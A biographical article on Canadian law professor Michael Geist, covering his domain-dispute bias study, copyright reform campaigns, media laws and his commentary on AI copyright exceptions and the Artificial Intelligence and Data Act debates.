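# Michael Geist: Canadian internet law scholar and commentator on AI policy

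## Education and academic career at the University of Ottawa

Michael Geist is a Canadian law professor who works on internet law, chiefly copyright, privacy and telecommunications. He has taught at the University of Ottawa since 1998. Canadians outside law schools mostly know him from his newspaper columns, blog and podcast. He has testified before parliamentary committees on AI regulation and has argued since 2017 that copyright law should leave room for machine learning.

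Geist took his first law degree at Osgoode Hall in Toronto, according to *About*, the biography on his website. He then earned master's degrees in law at Cambridge and at Columbia University in New York, where he also completed a doctorate, the J.S.D. The J.S.D. is a research degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and most practising lawyers never take one.

Geist joined Ottawa's Faculty of Law in 1998 and became a full professor in 2012. He belongs to its Common Law Section, which teaches the English-derived law that applies in most of Canada; a separate section teaches Quebec's civil law. He also worked in private practice in the early 2000s. His newspaper byline in March 2002 identified him as director of e-commerce law at the firm Goodmans, and CircleID's *Michael Geist*, a contributor profile on an internet-industry site, lists him as technology counsel to another large firm, Osler, Hoskin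 & Harcourt.

Geist's main research post is the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law. The federal government created the Canada Research Chairs program in 2000 to recruit and keep strong researchers, and it funds each chair for a renewable term of five or seven years, depending on the chair's tier. Universities nominate candidates, and outside reviewers judge the nominations. Geist already held the chair when he sat on a federal spam task force in 2004 and 2005, according to *Michael Geist*, a profile by EDUCAUSE, an American association for university computing. He still held it in 2023, which implies at least two renewals. The chair does not require him to support the government that funds it, and he has spent much of his tenure opposing government bills.

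Geist is also a faculty member of the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, according to his University of Ottawa profile. The Centre is a research group in the Faculty of Law that brings together professors from different branches of law who work on technology.

### The domain-name study

In August 2001, before copyright took up most of his time, Geist released a count of every decision to date under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, had adopted the policy in 1999 so that trademark holders could recover web addresses from cybersquatters without going to court. Cybersquatters register someone else's brand as a web address in the hope of selling or exploiting it.

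According to *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026), a complainant under the policy must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The complainant files with a provider, one of several organizations that ICANN has approved, and the provider appoints one or three panelists to decide the case. If the complainant wins, the company that registered the name for the registrant cancels it or transfers it to the complainant.

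Critics objected that providers had a reason to please complainants, because complainants choose which provider gets their business. In single-panelist cases, the provider also chooses the panelist who decides the case.

Geist examined whether the decisions supported the suspicion. *Fair.com?* (Geist, 2001), which the *Brooklyn Journal of International Law* published in 2002, covered all 3,094 cases that panels had decided by July 7, 2001. Four providers handled them: the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva; the National Arbitration Forum (NAF) in the United States; eResolution in Montreal; and the CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution. About 90% of complainants went to WIPO or NAF. Those two also found for complainants far more often than their competitors, according to figures in *Study says domain name disputes are unfair*, a news report by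 the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The table shows those win rates alongside the ones Geist published in 2002, after critics had replied. In a default case, the registrant never answered the complaint.

| Provider | Complainants' win rate, all cases to July 2001 | Default cases to February 2002 | Contested cases to February 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAF | 82.9% | 98% | 69% |
| WIPO | 82.2% | 92% | 70% |
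| eResolution | 63.4% | 79% | 50% |
| CPR Institute | 59.1% | – | – |

Panel size made a difference of similar scale. Complainants won just over 83% of cases before a single panelist and 60% of those before three. Both parties help choose the members of a three-person panel, so the provider has less control over the outcome.

Geist then looked at how providers assigned single-panelist cases. NAF had 135 panelists, so an even split would have given any six of them about 4% of the cases. Instead, six panelists decided 512 of 966 cases (53%) and found for the complainant 94% of the time. On the day the press reported the study, Geist (2001) told readers of a technology-policy mailing list, in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased*, that two panelists with a reputation for favouring registrants had received none of WIPO's 1,629 single-panelist cases. He also put the data online at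 UDRP Info, a companion website where anyone could look up a panelist's record.

The NAF figure is hard to reconcile with random assignment, but it does less to explain why complainants won so often overall. The Register's *Professor tears ICANN domain dispute policy to pieces* reports that WIPO's six busiest panelists took only 17.2% of its cases. WIPO's win rate was still within a percentage point of NAF's, so a handful of favoured panelists did not cause the high rate at WIPO.

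Geist proposed making three-member panels the default in every contested case. Each side would help choose one panelist, and the provider would choose the third from a list both sides had reviewed and accepted.

In the main reply, M. Scott Donahey argued that Geist had measured the wrong thing, because outcomes depend on whether anyone contests the case and hardly at all on who picks the panelist. Many registrants never answer a complaint, he said, and an unopposed complainant will usually win before any judge. The International Trademark Association, which represents brand owners, added that the policy exists for clear cases of abuse. It argued that careful complainants bring only strong cases, so a working system should produce a high win rate.

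Geist tested Donahey's objection by separating out default cases in an update covering 4,332 decisions, and reported the results in a newspaper column, *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse* (Geist, 2002). Defaults made up 54% of the total, and complainants won 94% of them. In contested cases, complainants won 68% before a single panelist and 46% before three. This 22-point gap is almost the same as the 23-point gap in the first study. The gap between providers also persisted.

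Defaults therefore do not account for the pattern, but another explanation remains possible. A registrant who wanted three panelists when the complainant had asked for one had to bear the cost, and Pinsent Masons put WIPO's fee for a dispute over one name at $1,500 for a single panelist and $3,000 for three. Registrants who pay extra for a bigger panel probably believe they have a good case, and more of them probably have a lawyer. Some of the 22 points may reflect better cases rather than fairer panelists, but comparing win rates cannot show how much.

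The trademark association's point about strong cases could explain a high win rate at every provider. But it could explain the difference between providers only if complainants had taken their weaker cases to eResolution, the provider least likely to rule for them, which would be an odd strategy. By the time of the update, eResolution had closed because, according to Geist, it couldn't compete with rivals that favoured complainants, and WIPO and NAF held close to 95% of the market.

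NAF's allocation of cases had also become slightly more lopsided. Its six busiest panelists now handled 56.4% of the single-panelist cases, and complainants won over 95% of those decisions. At NAF's average rates, complainants would win about 85% of a caseload with 54% defaults. Either those six were tougher on registrants than their colleagues, or NAF sent them an unusually large share of undefended cases.

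Later researchers have mostly found similar problems. Geist (2010) reported in a blog post, *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, that Zak Muscovitch had repeated the exercise and found one panelist handling nearly 10% of almost 10,000 NAF cases. Forum shopping, the practice of choosing a provider for its record of favourable rulings, has been harder to establish. Adjibi and colleagues note that recent studies comparing providers' market shares with their win rates were inconclusive. Their own, more detailed analysis used 90,153 English-language decisions between 1999 and 2024 to look for complainants' lawyers who switched providers in step with past win rates. By that measure, forum shopping may have affected up to a third of disputes. Geist's diagnosis has held up reasonably well over 25 years, but his remedy has not been adopted. Adjibi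 and colleagues write that ICANN has not enacted meaningful reforms, and a party must still request a three-member panel.

### The clinic, the textbook and public bodies

In the fall of 2003 Geist founded the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the Faculty of Law, where students work on real technology law files under the supervision of lawyers. The clinic's stated purpose is to argue for the public interest in policy debates where no lawyer otherwise would, and to help people and organizations that lack representation. Its first money came from an Amazon.com *cy-près* fund, and the Ontario Research Network for Electronic Commerce matched it. (*Cy-près* money is typically settlement money that a court directs to a related cause when it cannot practically reach the people it was meant to compensate.) In 2007 a large gift from two American professors, Pamela Samuelson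 and Robert Glushko, secured the clinic's future, and the clinic added their names to its full title.

In May 2008, CIPPIC students filed a complaint against Facebook under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation. That year the clinic also joined a coalition against a federal copyright bill that Geist also opposed.

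Captus Press published the third edition of Geist's textbook, *Internet Law in Canada*, in 2002. He was a member of the National Task Force on Spam, which recommended anti-spam legislation in 2005, and Parliament passed such a law in 2010. CircleID lists Geist, a critic of domain-name arbitration, as a director of CIRA, the organization that runs Canada's .ca domain. He has since served on the board of Internet Archive Canada and on an expert advisory board to the Privacy Commissioner. He also sat on the panel that advised Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, on digital strategy.

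### Honours

Two of Geist's best-known awards came from American advocacy groups that share many of his views. In 2008, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization on whose advisory board he sits, gave him its Pioneer Award, which recognizes contributions to freedom and innovation online. In 2010, Public Knowledge, a public-interest group in Washington, gave him its IP3 Award, which honours work on intellectual property, information policy and internet protocol.

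In 2013 Geist won the first Connection Award from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal agency that funds much of Canada's research in those fields. The award goes to a researcher who has engaged well with people outside the academy. It was worth $50,000, according to the University of Ottawa, and recognized a project on how copyright law might reconcile the rights of creators and users. SSHRC's *Connection Award Winner* credits the project with a key role in influencing policy-makers during the 2012 copyright reform, though SSHRC was judging work it had funded. It also notes that the Supreme Court of Canada has cited Geist's work in several copyright decisions. Geist described his aim as "to try to make a real connection between the research and public policy".

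In 2018 Geist received the Order of Ontario, the province's highest civilian honour. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada, a professional body, made him a fellow in 2023 for his work on privacy and access to information.

### How a federal bill passes or dies

Much of Geist's policy work follows the calendar of Parliament. A government bill usually starts in the House of Commons. It is introduced without debate at first reading, and members debate and vote on its general principle at second reading. A committee of members then hears witnesses, often including Geist, and conducts clause-by-clause review, voting on each provision and any amendments. The full House considers the committee's version and votes on it at third reading. The bill then goes through similar stages in the Senate, the appointed upper chamber. If senators amend it, the two chambers must agree on one text before royal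 assent makes it law. Unfinished bills die when the session ends, either because the prime minister has Parliament prorogued (closed until a new session opens) or because an election is called. After a prorogation, the House can vote to revive a government bill at the stage it had reached, but after an election the government has to introduce a new one.

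## Copyright campaigns, edited books, blog and podcast

Geist became widely known outside law schools in December 2007, when he used Facebook to organize opposition to a copyright bill that the government had not yet published. The government held the bill back, and Parliament did not pass copyright reform until 2012. Most of the debate in those years was about fair dealing and digital locks.

### Fair dealing and digital locks

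Fair dealing is the exception in Canadian copyright law that allows use of a work without permission for listed purposes such as research and education. A court first asks whether the use had a purpose on the list, which until 2012 consisted of research, private study, criticism, review and news reporting. It then weighs six factors from a 2004 Supreme Court ruling, *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, to decide whether the use was fair. The factors include how much of the work the person copied and whether the copy competes with the original. The Court described fair dealing as a user's right and told judges to interpret it generously. American fair use has an open-ended list of purposes, so a new kind of use can qualify there without a new statute.

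A digital lock is software, usually encryption, that controls how people can open or copy a file. *Fair Copyright for Canada* (Haggart, 2013), a political scientist's study of Geist's campaign, gives the example of Amazon's e-books, which open only on a Kindle or in the Kindle app. A law against breaking locks can cancel fair dealing in practice, because a student who is entitled to copy a passage for research still breaks the law if copying it means breaking the lock. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking most locks, with a limited set of exceptions.

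Canada had signed two WIPO treaties in 1997 that require some legal protection for digital locks. Geist accepted that requirement, but he wanted the law to punish people for breaking a lock only when they did it to infringe copyright. Canada's first attempt at reform, Bill C-60 of June 2005, took that approach. Geist wrote in his *Introduction* (2005) to a book of essays on the bill that it could serve as a model for other countries. The bill died when the Liberal government fell later that year.

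### The Facebook campaign

The Conservatives took office in 2006, and by late 2007 observers expected their copyright bill to follow the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Geist called the bill the "Canadian DMCA". According to IT World Canada, his main argument was that legal protection for digital locks would prevent people from using digital works for research, private study, criticism or news reporting.

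On December 1, 2007, Geist started a Facebook group called Fair Copyright for Canada and invited about 100 of his friends to join. The group had 11,000 members within a week and 41,670 by June 12, 2008, according to Haggart. By August it had 90,000, according to Maclean's *UOttawa prof heads digital copyright movement*. The group demanded a public consultation and asked members to write to politicians. Local chapters mostly ran themselves. In Calgary, the blogger Kempton Lam used the chapter's page to bring 40 to 60 people to the Christmas open house of Jim Prentice, the industry minister responsible for the bill.

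Prentice did not introduce the bill that month. In *No Canadian DMCA This Year*, Geist (2007) urged him to use the delay to consult the public. Haggart interviewed Conservative staff soon afterwards, and they confirmed that the campaign had caused the delay. Michele Austin, chief of staff to Prentice's predecessor, said that members of Parliament had "panicked". She also worried about losing young men who voted Conservative and the mothers of teenage boys. Prentice's chief of staff, Jean-Sébastien Rioux, blamed the trouble partly on misinformation and thought the government had explained the bill badly rather than written a bad bill.

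One activist estimated that only about one member in a hundred did anything in person. That would still have been about 400 people in June 2008, on a subject most politicians knew little about. The timing also helped, since the Conservatives had no majority and faced a hard vote on the war in Afghanistan, and nobody in Ottawa knew how seriously to take a Facebook group.

The government introduced the delayed bill in June 2008 as Bill C-61. It allowed some personal copying but banned breaking digital locks in most cases. Geist responded with a YouTube contest for 61-second videos about the bill. The bill lapsed when an election was called that fall.

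In 2009, the government held the consultation that Geist's group had asked for. It received more than 8,300 submissions, of which 6,138 opposed Bill C-61 and 54 supported it, according to Geist (2010), *The Final Copyright Consultation Numbers*. About 60% of all submissions were form letters from one website. In a post answering complaints about this, Geist (2010) pointed out that the recording and publishing industries had form letters too, and that only 25 people had sent them. The numbers are fair evidence that one side was much better at mobilizing people, but weaker evidence of what Canadians in general thought, since people chose whether to respond.

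### "Radical extremists" and the 2012 Act

The government introduced the next bill, C-32, in June 2010. It added many of the user rights the campaign wanted but kept the strict digital lock rules. On June 22, heritage minister James Moore, one of the bill's two sponsors, called its opponents "radical extremists". He told a business audience that some people the media treated as copyright experts did not believe in copyright at all, and urged his listeners to confront them until "they are defeated".

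Geist (2010), in *James Moore's Attack on Fair Copyright*, took Moore's remarks as aimed at him and thousands of others. Barry Sookman, a lawyer whose clients included the recording industry's trade association, thought Geist was twisting the minister's words. According to Sookman (2010), in *Minister Moore's Speech on C-32*, Moore meant people who posed as experts, misled the public and opposed copyright itself, not everyone who wanted changes. Sookman then asked who that might be and offered eleven blog posts as clues, three of them with Geist's name in the title. In the comments, he denied calling Geist an extremist.

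Moore's description does not match what Geist was saying at the time. In a comment on his own post, Geist told a reader that the bill would deserve broad support if the government fixed the digital lock rules, and that its compromises on fair dealing and damages were reasonable.

Bill C-32 died with the 2011 election, which gave the Conservatives a majority. They reintroduced it as Bill C-11, the Copyright Modernization Act. Geist (2012) reported in *Bill C-11 Committee Review Concludes* that the committee studying the bill adopted eight government amendments and defeated every opposition amendment. The Act received royal assent on June 29, 2012, and most of it took effect that November.

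On the day the House passed Bill C-11, Geist (2012) compared it with its predecessors in *The Battle over C-11 Concludes*. For the 2007 draft, which the government never released, he relied on documents obtained under the Access to Information Act. The table shows part of his comparison. Statutory damages are sums a court can award without proof of actual loss.

| Provision | 2007 draft | Bill C-61 (2008) | Copyright Modernization Act (2012) |
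|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing for education, parody and satire | No | No | Yes |
| Recording broadcasts to watch later | No | Limited | Yes |
| Copying a work to another format | No | Limited | Yes |
| Backup copies | No | No | Yes |
| Non-commercial remixes and mashups | No | No | Yes |
| Cap on statutory damages | No | $500, for downloading | $5,000, for all non-commercial infringement |

The Act's rules on digital locks took effect without the exception Geist wanted. The Act lets people make a backup copy or record a programme, but not if they have to break a lock to do it, and it bans trafficking in lock-breaking tools. In testimony that he posted as *Last Call on C-11* (Geist, 2012), he asked a Senate committee to recommend a fix that needed no amendment. The Act let the government create new exceptions by regulation, so it could permit lock-breaking for any purpose that did not infringe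 copyright. He said New Zealand, Switzerland and India already had rules of this kind. In *Canadian Copyright Reform In Force*, Geist (2012) called Canada's lock rules arguably stricter than the American ones, although individuals who break a lock for non-commercial reasons owe only the actual damages.

Geist credited public pressure for the first five provisions in the table, because no major lobby had shown much interest in them. He also acknowledged that broadcasters and telecom companies had won provisions of their own, and that the other sponsoring minister, Tony Clement, had made a difference. Haggart likewise concludes that the new user rights came largely from the campaign, but he describes them as a tactical concession. The prime minister's office made the decision on locks and, by Austin's account, wanted above all to satisfy the United States. Haggart had contributed a chapter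 to one of Geist's books, so he was not a complete outsider, but his best evidence comes from Conservative staff, who had little reason to flatter Geist.

Rights holders warned that adding education to the fair dealing list would let schools copy without paying. Geist told the senators that it was "fair dealing, not free dealing", because the six-factor test would still apply. After 2012, many schools and universities stopped buying licences from Access Copyright, the collective that licenses copying for writers and publishers outside Quebec. The collective puts the lost royalties at more than $200 million. Geist replies that universities now buy digital licences directly from publishers and spend heavily on them. Both claims can be true, because total spending can hold up while writers who depended on the collective's payments lose income. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that York University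 did not have to pay the collective's tariff, but it declined to decide whether York's copying was fair.

### The four edited books

Between 2005 and 2015 Geist edited four collections of essays, all free to read online. *In the Public Interest* (2005) examined whether Bill C-60 struck the right balance between creators and users. Geist (2005) announced the book on a mailing list and said it was the first major Canadian legal title published under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone share a work on stated conditions.

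User rights were a leading theme of the book's 19 essays, but the contributors disagreed about how to secure them. Carys Craig wanted Parliament to adopt American-style fair use. Abraham Drassinower thought existing law was good enough if courts took user rights seriously. In his own chapter, on competition, Geist argued for an explicit right to break digital locks in appropriate cases and for protecting the Competition Bureau's power to act against companies that abused them.

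*From "Radical Extremism" to "Balanced Copyright"* (2010) has 20 essays on Bill C-32. "Radical extremism" comes from Moore's remark. Nearly everyone in the dispute claimed the phrase "balanced copyright", including the government and an industry-backed campaign that Geist accused of faking grassroots support. The book's stated aim, quoted in a York University notice, was to get away from "sloganeering".

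In his chapter of that book, Geist challenged the best argument for strict digital lock rules, that the WIPO treaties required them. The treaties call for "adequate legal protection" against breaking locks that restrict acts the law does not permit. Geist read this as leaving each country free to allow lock-breaking for lawful uses. Mihály Ficsor, a former WIPO official who had helped prepare the treaties, argued that adequate protection must also cover locks on access and the trade in lock-breaking tools. Sookman agreed with Ficsor. The word "adequate" does not settle the dispute, and countries have implemented the treaties in different ways.

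*The Copyright Pentalogy* (2013) deals with five copyright rulings the Supreme Court issued on July 12, 2012. Geist (2013) noted that such cases usually reach the Court only once every few years. The essays discuss how far the rulings changed the law. The Court again treated fair dealing as a user's right and said copyright should apply the same way whatever the technology. It held, for example, that listening to a short preview before buying a song could count as research. Geist argued in his chapter that the rulings and the new Act together had brought Canada close to American fair use, though Parliament had never voted for it.

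*Law, Privacy and Surveillance in Canada in the Post-Snowden Era* (2015) examines whether Canadian law adequately limits what the country's own agencies can collect. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked documents on mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. Geist argued that the stronger oversight many proposed at the time was not enough, because watchdogs can only check whether an agency obeys the law, and the law itself allowed too much.

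The University of Ottawa Press published the last two books. Geist edits the press's first collection in which every title is open access, according to the University of Ottawa's *Professor Geist Wins Inaugural Open Scholarship Award*.

### The blog and Law Bytes

Geist was blogging regularly by the mid-2000s. During the copyright fight, he posted several times a day when a bill was near, often with government documents he had requested. His two main posts on the Act in June 2012 drew about 80 comments each. He also had a weekly column in the *Toronto Star* and the *Ottawa Citizen*.

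Much of this material appears more than once. Ten questions for Prentice ran in the *Hill Times*, a newspaper about Parliament, on December 10, 2007, and Geist (2007) posted them on his blog the same day. He also posts his opening statements to committees, and since 2019 he has turned testimony into episodes of Law Bytes, his podcast on law and technology. Episode 284, released on November 23, 2026, came from his appearance before a Senate committee on Bill C-22, which deals with police and security agencies' access to data. Repeating an argument this way brings it to several audiences, but the newspaper, transcript and podcast versions all come from one person.

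Other episodes are interviews or solo updates. In Episode 283, Geist talked to Sabine Witting about a French court's rejection of a social media ban for children under 15. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, Geist (2026) reviewed the digital bills before Parliament that fall. Episodes came out weekly at the time on YouTube and the usual podcast services.

Geist's telecom work has drawn objections too. In 2011, when large internet providers were charging customers extra for exceeding a monthly data limit, he published a report estimating that carrying a gigabyte cost a provider roughly eight cents. Bell Canada and other large providers rejected the figure. It covers only transport, not maintaining lines to homes or building enough capacity for peak hours, so it is a poor guide to what a whole subscription should cost. It is more relevant to the extra charges, which were many times higher.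 Geist's broader complaint was that the federal regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), had done too little to help smaller providers compete.

### The Online News Act

Much of Geist's writing in 2022 and 2023 was about two media laws. One of them, the Online Streaming Act, brought services such as Netflix and YouTube under the CRTC. Geist objected that the regulator would influence which videos and songs Canadians saw first. The Act was also numbered Bill C-11, because Parliament reuses bill numbers each session.

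The other law was the Online News Act, Bill C-18, which Parliament passed in June 2023. It requires the largest platforms to bargain with news organizations over payment for news on their services. If the two sides fail to agree, an arbitrator can choose between their final offers. By the government's figures, Google and Meta took about 80% of online advertising revenue in Canada, and more than 450 news outlets had closed since 2008. Publishers said the platforms profited from their reporting and that no single newspaper was strong enough to negotiate with them. Australia had passed a similar law in 2021, and payments to publishers followed.

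Geist objected mainly to payment for links. Anyone can link to a page without permission, and he thought charging for links would harm freedom of expression and the flow of information online. Links also send readers to publishers, so he doubted the platforms were taking anything. He also objected that a broadcaster could qualify for the money through its CRTC licence even if it produced no original news. He would have preferred a fund that platforms paid into, which would not put a price on linking.

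In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Geist had warned for months that Meta's threat to do so was serious, while ministers treated it as a bluff. Google made the same threat but settled that November. It agreed to keep linking to news and to pay $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining. The government had earlier estimated Google's share at $172 million.

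The law therefore raised money for journalism, which is its defenders' strongest argument. Geist still considered it a failure. He argued that some of Google's money replaced its existing deals with publishers, while Meta's payments stopped and news sites lost the readers who used to come from Facebook.

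## From copyright to AI regulation, 2017 to 2024

Geist came to AI policy through copyright. In May 2017, after a federal budget promised money for a national AI strategy, he argued in a *Globe and Mail* column that copyright law could keep Canadian companies from using the data they needed. By April 2023 he was urging the government to scrap its first AI bill and start again.

### The case for a data mining exception

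Developers normally have to copy the examples a machine-learning system learns from, so copyright can restrict what the system learns. Geist's *Why Copyright Law Poses a Barrier to Canada's Artificial Intelligence Ambitions* illustrates the problem with automated translation. The United Nations had released 800,000 human-translated documents in its six official languages, and software can learn to translate by comparing the versions. Treaties and diplomatic letters don't sound much like everyday speech, though. Translated novels and television shows would teach a system more, but most of them are under copyright.

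Geist thought fair dealing already allowed some of this copying, notably for research, but he doubted that it gave companies enough protection to bring a product to market. The law was more favourable to business than his doubts suggest, since the 2004 *CCH* ruling had accepted lawyers' work for paying clients as research. Still, few startups would want to be the test case, because no Canadian court had decided whether copying thousands of books to build a commercial product was fair.

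Geist proposed that Parliament either make the list of fair dealing purposes open-ended, as in American fair use, or add a text and data mining exception, which would let people copy works for computer analysis without permission. An exception gives companies more certainty, but its usefulness depends largely on its scope. His main example was Britain's exception, which prevents copyright owners from forbidding mining by contract but covers only non-commercial research, so a Canadian copy would have excluded the companies he was worried about.

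Both remedies relied on his view that machine learning does not harm the main purpose of the original work. That view was reasonable for translation and search, since a search index does not substitute for a novel. It is harder to defend for systems that generate stories and pictures, which can compete with the people whose work was used to train them.

Geist repeated the argument over the next few years, often word for word. *Canada's National IP Strategy* (Geist, 2017), a submission to the government that July, proposed a specific drafting change, adding "such as" before the list of fair dealing purposes. By October 2018 he had corporate allies. *Want to Keep Canadian AI Thriving?* (Geist, 2018) reported that Microsoft, the Montreal company Element AI and the software industry group BSA had all asked the House of Commons Industry committee for an exception. He pointed out that Microsoft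 and BSA were usually strong advocates for copyright, but they also stood to gain from the change. The committee recommended an exception for lawfully acquired works in 2019, but the government did not act on it.

In January 2024, during a government consultation on generative AI, Geist again called for the exception, now saying explicitly that it should cover commercial use (Geist, 2024, *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). He suggested pairing it with a requirement that companies disclose the content they had used for training, so that creators could keep track of their work. He also called for a new technical standard that would let rights holders keep their works out of large language models, much as website owners can already mark pages for search engines to skip.

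Otherwise he advised the government to wait. Courts in several countries were hearing cases such as *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, and he thought it premature to legislate on either the works used to train language models or the text the models produce. This advice fits awkwardly with his first recommendation, because training a language model is a form of computer analysis. A broad commercial exception would probably decide, in the companies' favour, the question he wanted to leave to the courts.

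Geist's evidence that models rarely reproduce their training data was weaker than he made it sound. One figure, 0.1% of outputs, came from GitHub's study of its own coding assistant. The other came from Somepalli and colleagues (2022), who found that 1.88% of an image generator's outputs closely resembled a training picture. Geist noted that they had searched only 0.6% of the training data. But a search that small misses any copy of the other 99.4%, so the true rate was probably higher. (Close resemblance is not always infringement, which cuts the other way.)

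His economic evidence also did not show that copyright was holding back Canadian AI. He observed that nearly all the foreign firms on Ottawa's list of approved AI suppliers came from places with a text and data mining exception or fair use, but 87 of the 121 firms on the list were Canadian. He also reported that Canada lagged in turning research into products, even though its AI talent was growing faster than that of the United States or Britain.

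### What AIDA would have regulated

The government introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. It contained three proposed laws: a replacement for PIPEDA, an act to create a tribunal for privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The first two had appeared in an earlier bill, but AIDA surprised many people, according to *Regulating AI in Canada* (Scassa, 2023). Teresa Scassa holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy, in the same faculty as Geist.

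Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" systems, a term the bill did not define. The table shows how much the cabinet or the minister would have had to decide later by regulation, which does not require a vote in Parliament.

| Duty in the bill | Left to regulations |
|---|---|
| Assess whether a system is high-impact | The definition of high-impact and the method of assessment |
| Reduce the risk of harm and biased output, and monitor the results | What those measures must involve |
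| Publish a description of the system | When and how to publish it |
| Give notice if a system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | What counts as material harm |
| Pay penalties for violations | Which violations, how much, and how to appeal |

The industry minister would have enforced the Act and could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system. The minister could have delegated this work to an AI and Data Commissioner, an official in the same department. That department also promotes the AI industry, so Scassa questioned how independent the enforcement would be.

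She also warned that parts of a law with this many details left unspecified might never take effect. Her example was the 2010 anti-spam law, under which individuals' right to sue was still not in force more than a decade later.

### Scrap it or pass it

On April 18, 2023, a group of researchers and technology executives published an open letter, circulated by the Montreal AI institute Mila, asking Parliament to adopt AIDA before the summer. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*, counted 78 signatories, including Mila's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers. The signatories called the bill "directionally sound" and argued that AI was moving too fast for Parliament to wait. They said that regulations could supply the detail and adapt as the technology changed, and that passing one of the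 first AI laws would show businesses abroad that Canada was a good place to buy trustworthy systems.

Hemmadi obtained an email in which a Mila executive, seeking signatures for the letter, wrote that the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had asked his AI advisory council for support on the bill. The email also listed Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who withdrew before publication.

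Geist replied on his blog the next day. He agreed that Canada needed AI regulation but objected that AIDA contained little besides principles and had never had a full public consultation. He welcomed the companion document the government had published to explain its intentions, but did not accept it as a substitute for a properly drafted law.

He then calculated that the House had at most 43 sitting days left before summer, too few for a proper review of the bill there and in the Senate. Bill C-27 also combined three bills, and because a committee witness typically gets five minutes to speak, an expert in both privacy and AI would have to choose between the two subjects. Geist proposed dropping AIDA, treating privacy reform as the urgent part and holding a real public consultation on AI. If the government insisted on keeping all three bills together, he wanted separate committees to study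 privacy and AI.

Geist was right about the calendar. The House approved the bill at second reading on April 24, but the Industry committee did not begin studying it until September 26 (Parliament of Canada, *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*). He was also right about the five minutes. When he and Scassa testified on October 26, both spent nearly all their opening time on privacy (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023), and Geist covered his objections to AIDA in a couple of sentences.

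The signatories were also right to warn that missing the summer deadline would mean long delays, as Canada ended up with no AI law. But passing AIDA in June 2023 would not have brought quick protection, because the government expected to need at least two more years to write the regulations. Scassa, who sat on Champagne's advisory council and did not sign the letter, told Hemmadi that "there aren't any prizes" for being first. She also doubted that regulations were as adaptable as the letter assumed. In Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023), she said the government was asking Parliament to sign "a blank cheque".

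Geist's alternative, a fresh consultation followed by a new bill, could easily have taken longer than the regulations. He did not address this delay or give a timetable in his post. He listed questions for the public to discuss but did not say what an AI law should require, so his case against this bill was stronger than his case for any particular replacement.

### The code of practice and the missing amendments

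The argument over consultation resumed that August. The innovation department, ISED, had begun holding sessions with companies and academics on a voluntary code of practice for generative AI, which would apply until AIDA took effect. Geist noticed an entry about this on a government website and tweeted about it. By his account, officials had posted the entry by mistake.

*Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI* (Hemmadi, 2023), published on August 12, described a draft with 13 possible commitments for companies, such as labelling AI-made content or testing their systems by trying to make them misbehave. After Geist's tweet, some observers worried that Ottawa was again limiting public involvement. The government formally announced the consultation on August 16, according to *Government of Canada Requests Comments on Code*, a bulletin from the law firm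 Blakes.

Geist said the government had negotiated the code in secret. ISED's own summary, *What We Heard*, says the department launched public consultations in early August. The department had held two round tables before it announced anything, so Geist's description fits the first weeks better than the department's does. His tweet probably hurried the announcement, but Hemmadi had also obtained the draft, so the story would likely have come out without Geist.

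Champagne released the final code on September 27, the day after he opened the committee's hearings on Bill C-27. At the first hearing, he promised changes including a fundamental right to privacy, a definition of high-impact systems, and separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked him to table the amendments so that witnesses could discuss them. Brian Masse of the New Democrats also asked to see the legal text. Champagne answered that the amendments would come at clause-by-clause review, after the witnesses had finished (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023).

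In *Why Industry Minister Champagne Broke the Bill C-27 Hearings*, Geist (2023) objected that dozens of witnesses would testify about a bill the government had already decided to change. He wanted the committee to suspend its hearings until it had the draft amendments. The members continued the hearings, but on September 28 they interrupted the Privacy Commissioner's appearance to pass a motion demanding the text. Champagne replied in early October with a letter that described the changes without giving all the wording. "This is a train wreck for no reason," Masse complained, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*.

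The text of the privacy amendments arrived on October 20 and that of the AI amendments on November 28, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*. By then the committee had held 10 of its 21 meetings for testimony. Those 10 dealt mostly with privacy, and most of the AI witnesses got to see the amendments. The outcome was therefore better than Geist had feared, mainly because opposition members had started asking for the text before he published his post.

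### Search engines and social media

In his October letter, Champagne conceded one of the critics' main points by moving the definition of high-impact systems into the bill. Six of the seven classes he listed covered employment, decisions about services, biometric information, health care and emergencies, courts and administrative bodies, and policing. The seventh covered AI that moderates or ranks content on online platforms, including search engines and social media.

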